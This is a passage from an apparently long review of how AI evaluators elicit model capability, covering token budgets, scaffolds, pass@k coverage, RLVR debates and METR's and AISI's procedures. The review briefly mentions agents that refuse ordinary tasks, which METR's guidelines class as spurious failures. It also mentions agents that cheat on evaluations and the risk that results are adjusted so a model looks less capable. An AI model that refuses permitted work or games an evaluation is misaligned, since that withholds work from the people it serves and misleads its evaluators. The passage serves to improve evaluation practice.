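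These results all come from one kind of task with five judges. The prompt also revealed that high scores were achievable, which a user with a new problem often wouldn't know. Part of the doubling therefore comes from that information rather than from better use of the budget. But the handoff helped even without that prompt, so the information doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### Tasks that gain little

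HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens for all six models. The agents' lack of tools may be one reason, since AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. But agents also had no tools or feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget still added about 8 points. McFadyen and colleagues list other possible causes of the HealthBench plateau, including missing medical knowledge, a grader that can't detect further improvement and an unsuitable scaffold.

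Kassianik and colleagues argue that defensive security work also gains little from larger budgets. They compared the capture-the-flag challenges with 31 questions that agents had to answer by investigating the logs of two simulated attacks. The table shows the gain in percentage points when the spending limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt.

| Model | Attack challenges | Defensive investigation |
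|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

In a separate run, doubling DeepSeek's limit again, to $4.20, added 0.9 points to its defensive score, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9. Kassianik and colleagues attribute the small gain to agents missing the key evidence early and spending the rest of the money on more searches.

However, GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern, and Claude had little room to improve because it already scored 91.3% on the defensive questions at the lower limit. The questions are also old and public. Without logs or tools, Claude earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%, probably in part because their training data included the answers. Recalling an answer uses very little of the budget. The results show that a larger budget raised scores little on this benchmark, but they are weak evidence about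 defensive work in general.

More search can lower a method's score in settings the search can't see. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to invent better machine learning methods and tested each method in several settings, such as different datasets. Sampling more proposals or allowing more rounds of experiments raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's best scores on the simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. The paper also tested two more intensive approaches. One kept a population of candidate programs and repeatedly modified the best of them, and the other updated a model's weights from the results of its experiments. Both could use the results from two settings, while a third stayed hidden. The visible scores held steady or rose, but the hidden score fell. A capability curve drawn only from the visible scores would not show that decline.

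### Training under a fixed budget

A curve can also flatten because of how developers trained the model. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems. During training they cut off each answer at a fixed length, and unfinished answers received no reward. They tested the models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with budgets up to 16 times the training limit.

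Qwen3.5-4B trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens scored 34.8 points higher than the original model when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. At the larger budget, the original model kept improving and used an average of about 27,000 tokens, while the trained model stopped after about 5,000. To make the trained model continue, the researchers removed its final answer and added the word "Wait" up to four times. It used more tokens but was no more accurate on AIME.

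An evaluator who tested only the trained model at several budgets would see its score level off and could conclude that it was unable to solve the remaining problems, although it could solve many of them before this training. The loss was much smaller on other tasks. A version trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens scored 2.2 points below the original on science questions at the largest budget, and 1.0 point below it on programming. All three models are very small by current standards, with roughly two to four billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

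## Does a scaffold draw out existing ability or add to it?

A new scaffold can raise a model's score from 20% to 45% in two ways. It may make the model succeed more often on tasks it already solved now and then, or it may let the model solve tasks it almost never solved before. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first effect elicitation, a narrower sense of the word than usual, and the second expansion. An evaluator with a poor scaffold can make up for missing elicitation by running more attempts, but if the expansion effect is large, no practical number of attempts in the old scaffold would reveal what the model could do.

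### Counting successes over many attempts

An average score can't show whether a scaffold draws out existing ability or adds to it. Suppose one setup always solves the first of two tasks and never the second, while another solves each task half the time. Both average 50% on a single attempt. After ten attempts at each task, the first setup has solved only one, and the second has almost certainly solved both.

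Researchers compare pass@1, the chance of success in one attempt, with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k gives coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once. If a new scaffold only makes existing successes more frequent, its lead over the old scaffold shrinks as *k* grows, because the old one eventually solves the same tasks. Part of the lead remains if the new scaffold also solves tasks that the old one can't.

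To estimate pass@k for one task, an evaluator runs *n* attempts, counts the *c* successes, and works out how often a random selection of *k* attempts would include at least one success. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible selections, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures, so

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

With ten attempts and two successes, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. Of the 252 possible selections of five attempts, 56 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Treating 2/10 as the true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 0.67, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

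### Five benchmarks, each with two scaffolds

Kim and colleagues optimised scaffolds with Meta-Harness, the automatic search described earlier, using Claude Opus 5 to propose the changes. On each benchmark, they compared the original scaffold with the optimised one. They also compared it with a stronger system that kept the original scaffold but used either a larger model or more reasoning effort.

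| Benchmark | Task | Model | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | Identify a disease from its symptoms | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| LawBench | Identify the criminal charges in a case | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| USPTO | Identify the starting chemicals of a reaction | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| HotpotQA | Answer a question by searching for facts | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
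| AppWorld | Do jobs in simulated apps by writing code | GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort |

In the first three benchmarks, the model receives a fixed input and answers. The original scaffold adds randomly chosen solved examples to the prompt. The optimised scaffold builds a memory from the same pool of examples and retrieves what is relevant to each case. The results after one attempt and after 64 attempts were as follows:

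| Measure | Original scaffold | Optimised scaffold | Larger model, original scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease, pass@1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Symptom2Disease, pass@64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench, pass@1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench, pass@64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO, pass@1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO, pass@64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On LawBench, the small model in the optimised scaffold beat the larger model by 16 points on one attempt. The lead was gone by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 attempts the small model was 4 points behind. In the optimised scaffold, the small model solved 49 of the 53 tasks it had solved at least once in the original scaffold, plus seven new ones. Those 49 tasks account for 21 points of the 25-point rise in pass@1, so the score rose mostly because the model succeeded more often on tasks it could already solve.

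The benchmark has only 100 cases, so the final 4-point deficit could be chance. However, the larger model also finished ahead on the fixed-input tasks when Kim and colleagues repeated the whole optimisation, for three runs in total. The small gain in coverage over the original scaffold is less certain, because it disappeared when they built the memory once and reused it for every attempt, although pass@1 stayed at about 44%. Rebuilding the memory had varied the prompt, which gives repeated attempts more chances to succeed.

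On the two interactive benchmarks, the optimised scaffolds came close to the stronger systems overall, or slightly beat them. The results differ on the tasks the benchmarks label as hard. The ranges below cover scaffolds from two separate searches.

| Hard tasks, pass@128 | Original scaffold | Optimised scaffolds | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (41 questions) | 70.7% | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.0% |
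| AppWorld (63 tasks) | 82.5% | 88.9% to 92.1% | 92.1% |

On HotpotQA, the difference is at most one extra question. On AppWorld, it is four to six extra tasks, which is better evidence that a scaffold can widen coverage, though the sample is still small. The high-effort system on AppWorld also had three times as long for each attempt.

Kim and colleagues tried to improve coverage on the hard HotpotQA questions by giving them more weight in the search for a scaffold. This raised pass@1 from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. None of the 40 scaffolds from one search beat the larger model on these questions at any number of attempts. Allowing 12 model calls and 12 searches per question, instead of four and two, didn't raise average coverage over the whole benchmark either. But with GPT-OSS-20B, an optimised scaffold reached 89.0% coverage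 on HotpotQA as a whole, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B in the original scaffold.

Scoring rules can make a change in format look like new ability. Under exact matching, Qwen3-32B had a lower pass@1 on HotpotQA than Qwen3-8B, partly because it wrote "Marcy Playground was formed first" where the expected answer was just the band's name. A scaffold could have gained points merely by shortening such answers. Kim and colleagues therefore accepted longer answers that contained the expected one, if a language model confirmed they were correct.

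An optimised scaffold can also reduce coverage on tasks it wasn't built for. When Kim and colleagues moved the text scaffold to three new classification datasets, it solved 6 to 11 points fewer tasks within 64 attempts than the original scaffold did. The optimised scaffold chose its prompt by the number and length of the possible labels, and one prompt allowed several labels per answer, which suits LawBench because a defendant may face several charges. But each customer query in Banking77 has exactly one label. When the model gave two labels for a query about getting a card in the United States, the answer was marked wrong even though one of the labels was right.

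### The George Litto question

The clearest case of a newly reachable answer is a HotpotQA question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. To answer it, the model had to find a short article about George Litto with its second search. In the original scaffold, the second query just restated the question. The search engine never returned the article in 128 attempts, and the model answered that the sources didn't mention the producer.

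The optimised scaffold searched instead for the name that the first search had identified. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and gave the right answer in 122. Chance can't plausibly explain the increase from 0 right answers to 122.

But it is less clear that the model gained an ability. Its weights were the same, and it could evidently answer correctly once it had the article, which the original scaffold had failed to put in the prompt. If Kim and colleagues had started from a scaffold that wrote better queries, they would have found no expansion on this question. Tasks are therefore "new" only relative to a particular starting scaffold, and a poor one makes the effect look larger.

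### Why interactive tasks leave more room

When the input is fixed, a scaffold can change the instructions and examples but not the facts of the case. In an interactive task, each action affects what the model receives next, so a single better query can add a fact to the prompt that repeating the old query would never have found.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore limit both the number of attempts (*k*) and the rounds of interaction in each attempt (*T*) when they measure success. In their example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, even a thousand attempts won't be enough unless the model already knows or guesses the answer. A second search lets the agent answer questions it otherwise couldn't,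 while more attempts mainly help with steps that sometimes go wrong.

But interaction doesn't guarantee a gain. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scaffold improvement with plain repetition on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. With tests to identify a correct attempt, five attempts in the unchanged scaffold solved an average of 82.0% of tasks across three models, while one attempt in each of five successive scaffolds solved 79.0%. On tasks that had played no part in the search, the original and improved scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. The original scaffold already had a command line, which can reach nearly everything these tasks require, so changes to the scaffold could add little access.

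Unfamiliar games gave a different result. ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in visual games whose rules it has to discover. Wang and colleagues started from a strong scaffold and let the agent revise its memory, instructions and tools as it played. The agent had 2,000 actions with or without these revisions. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to the maximum of 100. The agents' revisions included new tools for comparing consecutive frames. The score combines progress through a game with efficiency, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from levels the agents couldn't complete before.

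### The parallel dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers had already used pass@k to ask the same question about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, one original model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, while losing some others.

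Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that the original models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the original for up to 1,024 attempts on two years of AIME problems. Its advantage was smaller on easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. These results are somewhat uncertain because a small language model judged the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked a few cases by hand and found the original model's reasoning mostly valid. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved.

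Another reply is that a fall in total coverage can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, since 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ is practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can reduce the variety of the model's answers and leave it unable to solve other problems. They found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of previously solved problems were no longer solved. When they trained only on problems with no successes in the latest eight attempts, coverage rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems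 with rare correct solutions, where the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it happens to produce a right one.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Before each of three rounds of training, they taught the model from a stronger teacher's solutions to about 20 difficult problems, so their result doesn't show that rewards alone would have been enough. It fits Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model can widen coverage.

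All of these results are hard to interpret because the original models' training data is unknown. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on such problems raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those and on longer problems. Both sides could therefore be right, because reinforcement learning may draw out existing ability on problems like those a model has already learned to solve and add ability on somewhat harder ones.

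*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains how more reliable steps can produce a new ability. The chance of finishing a long task is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it finishes about once in 1,250 attempts, so 128 attempts would probably all fail. At 95% per step, it finishes more than a third of the time. The model could already do each step, but its ability to complete the task would look new. A scaffold that catches mistakes at each step can have the same effect, so drawing out existing ability on the steps can add ability on the whole task.

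Zhai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search for answers and tested it on 100 questions that required two dependent searches. Within 64 attempts, the trained agent solved five questions that the original model missed and missed one that the original solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among six questions would occur about one time in five. This is direct evidence from agents, but it is weaker than the argument about dependent searches.

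Unlike with training, an evaluator can usefully switch back to the old scaffold without losing anything. On LawBench, the two scaffolds together solved 60 of the 100 cases, the same number as the larger model, but they needed 128 attempts between them instead of 64.

### What pass@k can't settle

A model can fail a task 128 times in a row and still be able to solve it. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 128 about 28% of the time, and even a 2.3% chance would be consistent with that result at the usual 5% level. At either rate, a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a success. Some tasks that seem newly solvable may therefore have been solvable before, and some that seem lost may still be solvable. The seven gains and four losses on LawBench probably include tasks of both kinds.

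Raising *k* indefinitely doesn't solve the problem because, as Yue and colleagues note, even picking tokens at random would eventually succeed. Coverage is informative only at a number of attempts someone might actually make.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k even at realistic numbers of attempts. If a question has *L* possible answers, random guessing gets it right at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*L*)ᵏ. Kim and colleagues show that both scaffolds easily beat guessing after four and eight attempts on the datasets with a single label per case. But Symptom2Disease has only 22 possible diagnoses, so 64 random guesses per case would cover 94.9% of its cases, practically the same as the 94.8% and 95.8% in the table. Its pass@64 results are therefore almost no evidence about what the model can diagnose. Guessing is less of a problem on LawBench and USPTO because their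 answers are open-ended.

High coverage is easy to overinterpret. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that during reinforcement learning, a small model's pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its coverage over 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The high starting coverage suggests that the model could already solve most of the problems, but it can't explain the 2.4-point rise in coverage, and some of the successes before training may have been guesses.

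Coverage is also of little use to someone who can't recognise a correct answer. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Wang and colleagues' models solved about 68% of tasks on one attempt. With five attempts, they reached 82.0% when tests identified a correct one, but only 72.3% when the model had to choose. A developer with an automatic checker can also train a model on its rare successes, which may make them regular. Someone who needs a single answer on LawBench and can't check it would do better with the small model in its optimised scaffold, which scores 44% against the larger model's 28%, even though the larger model has higher coverage.

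## Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Stronger models generally need fewer instructions and fewer special-purpose tools than weaker ones. They still need some way to act, such as a command line, and they often gain more than weaker models from running longer. "Less scaffolding" can refer to any of these, so studies that seem to disagree may be measuring different things.

### What training has taken over

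Developers now train models to do much of what the first scaffolds had to prompt them to do, as Guo and colleagues describe. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) argues that models keep learning to do what parts of the scaffold did, and engineers keep deleting the parts they no longer need.

In 2024, METR gave several versions of GPT-4 the same 195 tasks in a simple scaffold that could run shell commands and Python code. The raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded about 5% of the time, and the June 2023 version succeeded about 30% of the time. METR put the gain at 26 points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

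METR then tried to improve on the 30% with better prompts, more tools and a rating model. The rating model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Together, these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

The 26 points may overstate the effect of training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The 8 points may understate what a scaffold could add, since METR left many obvious techniques untried. The result shows that OpenAI's training improved GPT-4 more than METR's additions did, but it doesn't show that stronger models gain less from scaffolds.

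### Moving a model to a simpler scaffold

If training replaces scaffolding, stronger models should lose less performance in a simple scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the spread between published scores in different scaffolds reportedly narrowed from about 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 4 for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The later figure mixes two models, and scores tend to bunch near the top of a benchmark, so the narrowing is weak evidence.

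Ramp, a company that sells finance software, ran a more direct comparison in late 2026. It tested models on programming tasks in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. A blog post, *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026), compared the results for 13 models with their scores on a general index of ability. The table shows the three largest and three smallest losses from switching to the generic scaffold.

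| Model | Ability index | Own scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

The two strongest models in the table lost almost nothing, but the tendency for stronger models to lose less falls just short of statistical significance across all 13 (*p* = 0.051), and ability explains only about 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, though their ability scores are nearly the same. A model's maker may matter as much as its ability, since both Claude models did well in the generic scaffold and both GPT models did badly.

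A larger study found a much weaker trend. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested 12 models in a bare scaffold and in four scaffolds made for everyday users, with about 100 tasks in each of four settings. For each extra point a model scored in the bare scaffold, it gained 0.065 points less from the other scaffolds (95% interval 0.022 to 0.108). A model that scored 50 points higher would gain only about 3 points less. This estimate allows for unlucky runs in the bare scaffold, which make a model look both weaker and more improved by the switch.

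The strongest results for a minimal design come from *Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its scaffold has a prompt of about 200 words and a single tool, a command line. The model sets its own time limits for commands, edits its own context and can check a meter of its usage. With leading models from three companies, Freehand beat Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI in all 11 combinations of model and task area. Its average lead was 5.1 points, at 49% lower cost. With weaker models, the companies' own scaffolds did better. Zeng and colleagues conclude that fixed rules help weaker models but restrict the best ones.

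They designed the winning scaffold themselves, so an outside test would be more convincing. The only one so far is very small. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on eight short tasks, in a minimal scaffold and in one with a fixed workflow. Both models passed all the ordinary tasks in both scaffolds. The only failures came from a program that took 35 seconds to build, because the stricter scaffold stopped every command after 20 seconds. Haiku, the weaker model, did no worse in the minimal scaffold, but the tasks were probably too easy to show whether it ever needed more structure.

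### Checks for weaker models

Checking finished work can help a weak model a lot but only raise the cost of running a strong one. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) had agents build the same web service ten times with automatic checks and ten times without. A run counted as a success only if the service passed all 178 tests in a separate suite.

GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the checks and in all 10 with them. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, succeeded in every run with or without them, but the checks raised its average cost from $0.41 to $2.68 per run. Luna with the checks cost $0.27, less than Sol without them.

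Luna's improvement is too large to be a likely result of chance, but the checks may not account for all of it, because the agents that had them also received specifications and examples that the others lacked. Sol already had a perfect score, so the experiment couldn't have shown any benefit for it, though a test on a harder service might have. The test also covers only one application, and Jain founded a company that makes testing tools for this kind of software.

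Wang and Huang tested a model of about two billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, in their scaffold Mingbird. The model scored 0.86 out of 1 on 18 new tasks with all six completion controls and 0.71 with only one. Wang and Huang also tried using the prompt to tell the model to verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. This didn't measurably narrow Mingbird's lead over other scaffolds, so the small model seems to have needed software that ran the check.

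Mingbird's lead over its best rival was 0.55 with the two-billion-parameter model, 0.08 at four billion, 0.13 at 12 billion and 0.05 at 35 billion. With 18 tasks per model, the last three figures are too close to establish a trend. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) looked for a trend among even smaller models. Removing the checks lowered the score by 0.08 at 0.75 billion parameters and by 0.12 at 1.9 billion, but both intervals include zero. The checks clearly help some very small models, but we can't tell from these experiments how quickly the benefit fades as models get larger.

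### Where stronger models gain more

Starace's results went against the prediction that stronger models would vary less between scaffolds. Some scaffolds also require skills that weak models lack. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a design in which a second copy of the model reviews each proposed action and can replace it. The table compares this design with an automatically optimised scaffold on USPTO, the benchmark about a reaction's starting chemicals.

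| Model | Change in score with a reviewer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +4.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −1.0 point |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −12.0 points |

Qwen, the weakest of the four models, replaced 66% of the actions it reviewed and did more harm than good. The stronger models' small gains could be due to chance, but Qwen's large loss suggests that extra model calls help only if the model can judge its own work.

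Leading models can also gain a lot from a scaffold when the task is unfamiliar. On the visual games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter scaffold, which also cost about a third less, according to the Chinese news article *AI竞争胜负手转向Harness* (Huxiu, 2026). When models revised their own scaffolds in an experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues on the same games, Claude Opus 4.8 gained twice as many points as the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

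Stronger models also take on longer tasks, which need scaffolding that short tasks don't, such as a way to save progress. Huxiu describes an agent that played the factory-building game *Factorio* for seven days, using 633 subagents and producing more than 23 million tokens. It made a serious mistake but could continue because the scaffold had saved its progress.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes parts of a scaffold that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as step-by-step instructions, from parts that manage context or divide up the work. The former tend to become unnecessary as models get stronger. The need for the latter doesn't obviously depend on how strong the model is, and any task longer than the context window will need some scaffold.

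Whether stronger models need less scaffolding may also depend on the kind of model. After 432 runs, *It's Not the Capability* (2026) rejected the idea that the need for structure falls steadily as models improve. A leading chat model did better with a light scaffold, while a leading reasoning model did better with a strict one. The study tested only one leading model of each kind, so the difference could come from those two models rather than their kinds.

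### Models that fit one scaffold

Training can also make a model dependent on a particular set of tools. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when their tools changed. A strong model may therefore score badly in a well-designed scaffold because it was trained with different tools.

A scaffold can suit a model poorly even when the model hasn't been trained in a different one. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) used an automatic search to build scaffolds for software security tasks. The scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points but raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5. A scaffold built for Gemma raised its rate by 32.2 points. The Muse-Glimmer scaffold apparently contained general repair procedures that Gemma lacked and GPT-OSS didn't need.

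### Instructions, tools and compute

Comparing whole scaffolds can't show which parts a stronger model can do without. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore built one scaffold and changed its parts separately. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3, from 30 billion to 550 billion parameters, and one model from another family, Mistral-Medium-3.5. The table shows how many percentage points each part added on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Context management here means removing old tool results and then, if necessary, summarising the earlier conversation.

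| Part added | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral 128B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that the model keeps updating | +11.6 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Special tools, in addition to a command line | +15.0 | +1.6 | −3.6 | +23.2 |
| Context management, 32,000-token window | +11.8 | +30.8 | +49.2 | +51.2 |
| Context management, 128,000-token window | +0.4 | +3.8 | +6.0 | +1.2 |

The evidence that stronger models need less scaffolding is best for elaborate instructions. Without a plan, the smallest Nemotron ended 69% of its runs before editing anything, compared with 28% with one. The larger models started editing without that help, and none of their small losses from planning was statistically significant. Planning still cut costs by about 30% for the 550B model and Mistral, mainly because they did less checking after an edit. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent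 Harnesses* (2026) also reports that leading models completed its tasks without the general guidance in commercial prompts. Claude Code and Codex cost about twice as much as plain ReAct loops, with little difference in accuracy.

Most strong models also depend less on special tools, but Mistral is a clear exception. With the special tools, it was about as good at the repairs as the largest Nemotron, but without them its score fell by 23 points. With only a command line, it ended a third of its runs without editing a file. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, it scored 6.7 points higher without the special tools. So its need for them depends on the task, its general ability and probably its training. The smallest Nemotron had a similar problem, because it kept calling tools that Fan and colleagues had removed.

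These results don't show that strong models can do without basic tools, because Freehand, Ramp's generic scaffold and the stripped-down version in this experiment all kept a command line, which lets a capable model write whatever other tools it needs. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long documents, one task was to find the memos that didn't fit with the rest. An agent in mini-SWE-agent could use the command line to collect the facts in a table and check them with a short program. It found all of them for $0.58, while another scaffold found 92% for $7.23.

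Stronger models show no sign of needing less compute. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models gained more than older ones from larger token budgets, and an agent needs context management to keep using its budget after the conversation outgrows the context window. With a window of 32,000 tokens and no context management, the largest Nemotron fixed 6.4% of the bugs, fewer than the smallest one's 9.4%. With context management, the largest fixed 55.6% and the smallest 21.2%. The largest model's runs were longer, so they probably overflowed the window more often. A window of 128,000 tokens removed most of the problem on these repairs, but a longer task would fill that too.

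## How do evaluators try to reach a model's full ability?

No evaluator can try every scaffold, prompt and budget, and a setup that suits one model may hold another back. So evaluators spend a limited time looking for a good setup for each model, then score the model with the best one they found. The search and the scoring need different tasks, to avoid overfitting.

### The procedure

The steps below combine advice from METR, AISI and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

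1. Split the tasks into development tasks, for adjusting the setup, and test tasks, for the final score. Don't look at the test tasks while adjusting anything.
2. Start with a scaffold that already works and gives the model at least a command line and a way to manage long runs. Try it on a few tasks to catch bugs, then record a baseline score on the development tasks.
3. Read the failed runs and write down why each one failed.
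4. Fix the failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability, such as cut-off instructions or a broken tool. Then try to reduce the rest with better prompts, tools, budgets or fine-tuning.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the main causes of failure are gone or resist fixing, then freeze the setup.
6. Run every test task several times.
7. Look through the results for cheating, scoring errors and agents that ran out of tokens or time. Rescore or rerun where necessary.
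8. Report the setup together with the score.

A success rate doesn't show why an agent failed, so evaluators also read the records of its test runs, though this is slow. AISI reviewed 6,390 such records for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tool use, which the success rate alone would have counted as ordinary failures.

Evaluators disagree about how to split tasks between tuning and the final test. The network suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, while METR uses a small development set and a larger test set. A big tuning set makes sense for an automatic search that tries dozens of scaffolds and could easily overfit. But on a 100-task benchmark, the network's split leaves about 25 tasks for the final test, where a score of 50% has a standard error of 10 points. The network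 calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

### Failures that further work could fix

METR's GPT-4-era guidelines for elicitation describe how to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. The evaluator sorts failures by how easy they would be to fix and treats each kind differently.

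| Kind of failure | Examples | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, waits for a person's approval, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left | Fix all of them | Fix and rerun, patch by hand and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult concept or loses track of its goal | Make an honest attempt to fix them | Leave as failures |
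| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the five most important types, or decide to patch them | Leave as failures, or patch them if that was the decision |

Failures caused by a bug in the scaffold or the task are always spurious, but those caused by a model's bad habits are harder to classify. METR counts a habit as spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could notice and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and the model keeps erring in the same direction. For example, always underestimating the difficulty of tasks is a spurious failure, but sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating it is probably a real one.

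This sorting can change a score a great deal. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, and its failures consist of 15 spurious ones, 10 trade-offs and 35 real ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score from 40% to 55%, and counting the trade-offs too raises it to 65%. Both adjusted scores are probably too high, because an agent that refused at the start might have failed later anyway. Fixing the causes of the spurious failures and rerunning those tests takes more work but gives a better estimate. If nine of the 15 then succeed, the score is 49%.

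The method depends heavily on judgement. When METR wrote the guidelines, it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure differ in how easy they are to fix. It therefore lists warning signs. If the score is much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluator may have overfitted the setup. If repeated runs at one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the task may be ambiguous or reward a lucky guess. And if exclusions and reruns lower the total score, someone may be trying to make the model look less capable.

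The evaluators finish by stating that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR recommends checking this by having another team try to beat the score, which is a much better test than the statement alone.

### How METR and AISI work in practice

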